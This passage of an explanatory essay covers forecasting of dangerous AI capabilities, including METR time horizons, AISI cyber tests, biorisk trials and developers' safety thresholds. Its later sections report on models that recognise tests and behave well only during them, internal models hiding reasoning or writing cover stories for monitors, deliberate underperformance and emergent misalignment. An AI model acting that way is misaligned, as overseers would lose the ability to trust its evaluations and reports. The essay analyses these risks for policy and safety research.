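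|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

A model that is 90% reliable on each step would fail all ten attempts about 70% of the time, but the average number of steps it completed would distinguish it from a much weaker model. AISI plots this average against the number of tokens each model used, so its ranges offer some warning before a model first completes an attack.

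On the same assumptions, success in six of ten attempts corresponds to about 98.4% reliability per step, and success in three of ten to about 96.3%. But ten attempts are too few to show that the two models differ, because equally good models would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

The formula leaves out retries and differences in difficulty between steps, so the percentages are not measurements of Mythos Preview. The simulated networks were also small and undefended. AISI is adding active defenders to its ranges because a real company might notice an intruder partway through an attack.

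Multiplying the reliabilities of an attack's steps explains why complete attacks could appear suddenly. It explains less about the narrow tasks, because AISI had already based its trend on older models' results on the same kind of all-or-nothing test. If an agent has a constant risk, in each minute of work, of a mistake that makes it fail the task, halving that risk doubles the length of task it can complete. That length doubles steadily only if the risk halves at regular intervals, and the two spring models seem to have cut the risk much faster on AISI's tests.

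### What METR's time horizons can and can't settle

AISI's measure is a version of METR's time horizon, which covers software tasks more broadly and is the usual evidence for how fast AI agents are improving. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. For most tasks it has also paid skilled professionals to do the work, and it averages the times of those who succeeded. It then fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

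P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A particular dangerous task could fall in any of these groups, so the horizon is weak evidence of whether the model can do it.

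By mid-2026 the measurements had become too imprecise to show whether Mythos Preview was a jump. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That twelvefold range is about 3.6 doublings. AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons at 80% success had been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the range covers about 15 months of progress, so a sudden jump equal to a year's progress could go undetected.

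Newer models were even harder to measure. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It had no value for GPT-5.5. METR (2026) had also found that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved nearly every task. Correcting one mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, but this doesn't rule out a jump, because the test has too few hard tasks to detect one.

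*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The Information reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). At the older rate of doubling every 4.2 months, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would have grown to about 38 hours by Astra's release, close to a 40-hour week. This fits steady progress, but it is a weak test because the starting point is so uncertain and the set of tasks has changed.

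The results were much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is on firmer ground than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every task equally raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. (If METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.)

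For safety, the level matters as well as the slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at recent rates. If a policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a set horizon, the safeguards could arrive five months too late even if everyone agreed on the slope.

### One model, two scores

The way testers set up a test can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that bring out a model's abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, both on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model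 keeps available as it works.

The parameters were the same both times, so the 37-point difference isn't an ability that Astra gained during training. The standard score allows fair comparisons between models, but an attacker will use whatever tools work best, so it may be the wrong score for judging danger. If someone compares an older model's standard score with a newer model's best score, part of the jump will come from the change of tools.

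AISI makes a similar choice in its cyber tests. To keep results comparable over time, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on the narrow tests. It allows up to 100 million on the ranges, and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. Without the 2.5 million limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. These models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the limit probably makes the spring jump look smaller than it was.

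Elicitation also affects what a failed test means, because a failure shows only that the model failed with the tools it had. GLM 5.3 managed to attack the Firefox browser but not Chrome, and Epoch's researchers say that better prompting might be enough to change that.

### Forecasts that models overtook

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but recent progress looked faster, so she raised her median to 24, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Five weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and in March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecasts felt "much too conservative". If a working week means 40 hours, Astra reached the top of her range months before the end of the year. Her forecast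 had given too little weight to the faster recent progress.

A forecast about reasoning without written steps did worse. Overseers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, so work that it can do without writing anything is harder to monitor. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for unwritten reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. AISI put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 30 minutes on math problems alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers who made the forecast, gave an estimate in line with AISI's, which meant that progress they had expected to take years took a few months.

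*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports another forecast, by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the two ranges meet at 1.3, so METR's estimate doesn't clearly refute it.

These forecasts were all too low, but they were forecasts of benchmark results and similar measures. Some forecasts about ordinary work look too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI agents can do inside real companies. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than those extrapolations implied.

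Both sides can use the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, but the October rates are still far below what a time horizon of a week would suggest, since a model with that horizon should succeed more than half the time on a task of a few hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

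The two measures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's staff choose what to hand over, and as agents improve they may hand over harder work, which would hold the success rate down. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, while much of a researcher's job depends on knowing the project. Forecasting danger therefore depends on which kind of task an attack resembles. Finding a flaw in a browser is well suited to an AI agent, because it's clear whether an exploit works. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Making a virus, by contrast, involves a lot of messy physical work.

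### Virology tests and a laboratory trial

The clearest case of experts underestimating models on a test comes from biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Most of the experts expected that a model would first match a top team of virologists on a written test of practical laboratory problems after 2030. The institute had the comparison run and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

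The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if models reached that level on the test. Models reached it about five years earlier than the experts had predicted.

AISI's results show the same pattern on written questions. People with doctorates or similar experience answered 38% of its biology questions and 48% of its chemistry questions correctly. Models have since far surpassed them in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. AISI adds that knowledge alone falls far short of the help an experienced researcher gives in a laboratory.

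Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested that next step in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, and half could use only the internet. The researchers found no significant benefit from the models. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

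These percentages represent four and five people, respectively. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Like any all-or-nothing score on a long series of steps, the measure also gives no credit for partial progress. The results on single tasks, however, slightly favored people with models, who did better on four of the five, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the range around that estimate included the possibility of no improvement.

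AISI reached a more worrying conclusion in its own work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recovering a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet. The two findings can both be true, because a model may remove most of the difficulty of planning while a beginner can still make mistakes in the many steps of carrying out the procedure, such as contaminating the cells.

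The trial is therefore good evidence that a high score on a virology test didn't translate into large practical help in mid-2025. It tells us much less about late 2026, because the models that the participants used are more than a year old, and later ones may give better advice on what went wrong in the lab. If help with each step has been improving gradually, the completion rate would be the last measure to show it.

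### Harmful dispositions

A model's readiness to cause harm can also change separately from its abilities, and the evidence on how suddenly this happens is mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the same effect appeared in smaller models during a short stretch of fine-tuning, along with an abrupt change in the parameters being trained. Awareness of being tested seems to develop more gradually. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked inside 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters for signs that they distinguished tests from ordinary use, and found that these signs grew smoothly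 stronger with size. Tracking one model through fine-tuning is different from comparing finished models, so these results don't show that harmful tendencies inherently develop more suddenly than test awareness. Test awareness may be the bigger problem for forecasters, because a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it, which makes every other measurement less reliable.

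## How developers and regulators try to notice a dangerous ability in time

Nobody can reliably forecast when a dangerous ability will appear, so developers test for it under policies that share a basic design. A developer names abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each one it sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Because an ability can grow between tests, the developer also sets a lower warning level, which should leave time to prepare the safeguards before a later model reaches the threshold.

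Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and regulation in California, New York and the EU builds on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI.

### The first test intervals

The early policies scheduled tests by "effective" computation, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method makes each operation twice as useful, the same amount of computation counts double.

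| Policy | Increase in effective computation between tests | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | none given |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computation away from the threshold. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective computation could then grow fourfold before the next. The developer could still add safeguards during the remaining 1.5-fold increase before the threshold.

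Setting a warning level this way requires knowing what a model trained with six times the computation will be able to do. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in its first year it couldn't predict this with confidence and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Predicting that far ahead is hard. Snell and colleagues later fine-tuned small models to predict abilities in advance, but their predictions fell short of a sixfold margin on all four benchmarks they could check.

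The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had also left out basic ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its testers wouldn't have to rush. Rushed testers can miss an ability that a model already has, but a longer interval gives new abilities more time to develop before the next test.

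### How much an ability can grow between tests

An ability that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons, grows about 2.8 times in six months (2^(6/4)). If it doubles every 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024, it grows about 4.1 times.

The developer also needs time to install safeguards. If tests are T months apart, safeguards take S months and the ability doubles every d months, then

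threshold / warning level ≥ 2^((T + S)/d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and safeguards take two months to install. The table shows the highest warning level that leaves enough time to install them.

| Time between tests | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 hours | 12 hours |
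| 6 months | 10 hours | 6 hours |

The warning level must be lower still to allow for measurement error. ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3 plausible for METR's figures. If the measured horizon could be too low by that factor, the 10-hour warning level has to drop to about four hours.

Suppose a model tests at eight hours, just under the 10-hour warning level. A month later, the trend implies 9.5 hours, but the developer finishes a new model that can manage 95. The spring 2026 models beat the trend on AISI's hacking tests by about the same factor of ten. The new model has passed both the warning level and the threshold five months before the next scheduled test. Monthly testing would reveal this sooner, but the safeguards would still be two months away.

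Widening the margin doesn't help much. To allow for a tenfold jump, the developer would have to lower the warning level from ten hours to one, and GPT-5 had already passed two hours on METR's tasks in August 2025. Every leading model since then would have triggered the warning, so the developer would no longer learn anything about a particular model from it.

A better rule is to test every new model before anyone uses it, and keep it out of use until the safeguards are ready. This works however fast the ability grew, as long as testers know what to look for and the model can't do harm during testing.

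### What the rules require in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. A May update refined how it reports on individual models between Risk Reports. The rewrite also dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. GovAI's analysts thought, on balance, that it was better to drop the commitment openly than to retain promises the company wouldn't keep.

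Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because test results had turned out to be hard to interpret. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that the company had hoped thresholds would be clear signals for the whole industry to act on, but found a "zone of ambiguity" around them. In the same month, for example, according to its log, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

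OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved away from fixed multiples of computation. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties safeguards to two levels of ability, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets an alert threshold so that testers get a warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

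The duty to forecast makes companies write down an expectation that regulators can later compare with what happened, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. A company that shared most biology experts' view of when a model would match a top team of virologists could have met the duty in good faith and been wrong by about five years.

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It requires safeguards before such a model is released. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and needs safeguards during development too.

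On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber ability. OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution, because it had not established that the model met the definition.

By August there was much stronger evidence that cyber abilities were advancing quickly. AISI had found that GPT-5.5 was well ahead of the trend, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began a limited release, with the full cyber abilities available only to a small group of testers.

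The precautionary approach worked in one respect, because OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was sure they were needed. But the first Critical model came only 208 days after the first High one, little more than a six-month test interval. A developer that tested on that schedule and waited for firm evidence could have had only one chance to notice the High ability before a model reached Critical.

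It is hard to say whether Astra was a jump. AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7 times in those 208 days. But OpenAI defines its levels in words, so nobody can say whether going from High to Critical takes a threefold improvement or a thirtyfold one.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic had trouble telling whether it had reached its threshold for AI research, even though the threshold includes a number. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have without AI. Anthropic can count this condition as met if it observes or expects the doubling.

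*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what the company told investors in successive stock-market filings. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 9 it published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and did not think this model alone had met the threshold. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

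The measured figures were close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic's Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's numbers and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

Using a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmark scores prove that progress has doubled, the faster research has been under way for months. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic doesn't specify in its filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it withheld its forecasts from METR's public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders,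 who defends this by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster and make the danger worse. Giving the forecasts to a regulator in confidence would address much of that concern, and the EU's duty to forecast could be used for this.

### Should policy assume gradual growth or jumps?

CSET notes that the US House Science Committee described the original paper on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The paper that criticized it did not make so strong a claim.

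If growth is gradual, regular tests are enough, and stricter rules impose delays for little benefit. Some evidence suggests that forecasters can keep up. In forecasting competitions run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, participants in 2021 badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tests a year later, but their 2022 predictions for 2023 were much more accurate. Gradual growth would also make OpenAI's "iterative deployment" reasonable. The company releases models and strengthens safeguards as problems appear, which is safest if the first problems are small.

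David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, no longer accepts this. After resigning, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and called for the kind of care taken in nuclear power and aviation, according to Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

Those who expect jumps can also point out that good tests take a long time. CSET cites trials of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. The trials found no significant help, but developing and running them took almost a year after the model's release. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so the results would describe a model that was long out of date.

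In 2024 Anthropic considered its weak predictions acceptable because abilities were growing smoothly. But its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, now lists among the limitations of its safety case that abilities and harmful tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

If a developer prepares for a sudden jump in ability that never comes, it loses time and money. In November, for instance, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a long time in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. If a developer wrongly assumes that abilities will grow gradually, it may have a dangerous model in use without safeguards. Trend lines are good enough for deciding when to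 start building safeguards, but they are a poor reason to let people use a new model before it has passed its tests.

### Limits on computation, on ability or on loss

Regulators also have to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to developers whose models exceed 10²⁶. A developer knows the amount of computation before training starts, without anyone having to guess which abilities to test. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods can greatly improve a model without more computation or parameters, as they did for the math scores that Zhang and colleagues studied.

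Thresholds based on tested ability are closer to what regulators care about than thresholds based on training computation. But they depend on how well testers can draw out a model's abilities, and a test can't cover an ability that nobody has thought of. The two kinds of threshold work best together, so that developers who exceed the computation threshold have to run tests, and the safeguards they need depend on the results.

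OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a third option in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on limits tied to a base model's loss and not exceed them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He published OpenAI's figures, measured on its internal code.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent to guessing evenly among | Ability that appeared, according to Pachocki |
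|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 tokens | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 tokens | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 tokens | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 tokens | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses, and that he doesn't know what will come next. His proposal would therefore use the quantity that researchers can predict to limit the abilities they can't. Developers could see roughly when they would reach a limit, but they would have no scientific basis for choosing 0.70 over 0.72. (Du and colleagues' loss threshold for exam questions had the same weakness.)

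The proposal also misses abilities that come from later training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived in that period, so a limit on loss would have registered almost none of the progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and therefore wants the limits to use other measurements too.

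Losses are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft could report a comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. For now, the published figures are more useful as a record of progress than as a safety limit.

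### Models that recognize tests

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an essay by a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, argues that this assumption is failing. Models can increasingly work out their circumstances from safety documents and the code they run in. If testers set a trap by appearing to give a model new freedom, the model may recognize the trap and behave well. The researcher fears that if models become any more capable, reassuring test results may no longer be trustworthy.

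This theory is hard to test, because good behavior fits it as well as bad behavior does. It could still be true, and there is some independent evidence of concealment. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarizes a November 24 Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

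A model can more easily fool tests of what it would choose to do than tests of what it can do. It can pass a test of its intentions just by behaving well until the test ends. Hiding a hacking ability requires it to fail on purpose, and testers may be able to expose this by fine-tuning it on the task. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as limitations that Anthropic may underestimate both these abilities and how often models recognize tests.

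### Danger before release

Many safeguards apply at release, but a company's own staff and agents may use a model for months before then. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees at both companies have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents broke into a real company while OpenAI was testing them.

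Rules on developers' internal use of their models are still weak. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's August Risk Report does describe a review before internal deployment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to report risks from internal use, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

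On November 30, Amodei proposed a stricter rule that would require companies to assess the risks before they begin training a new model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. This would close much of the gap between training and release. But there is no model to test before training begins, so that assessment would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities.
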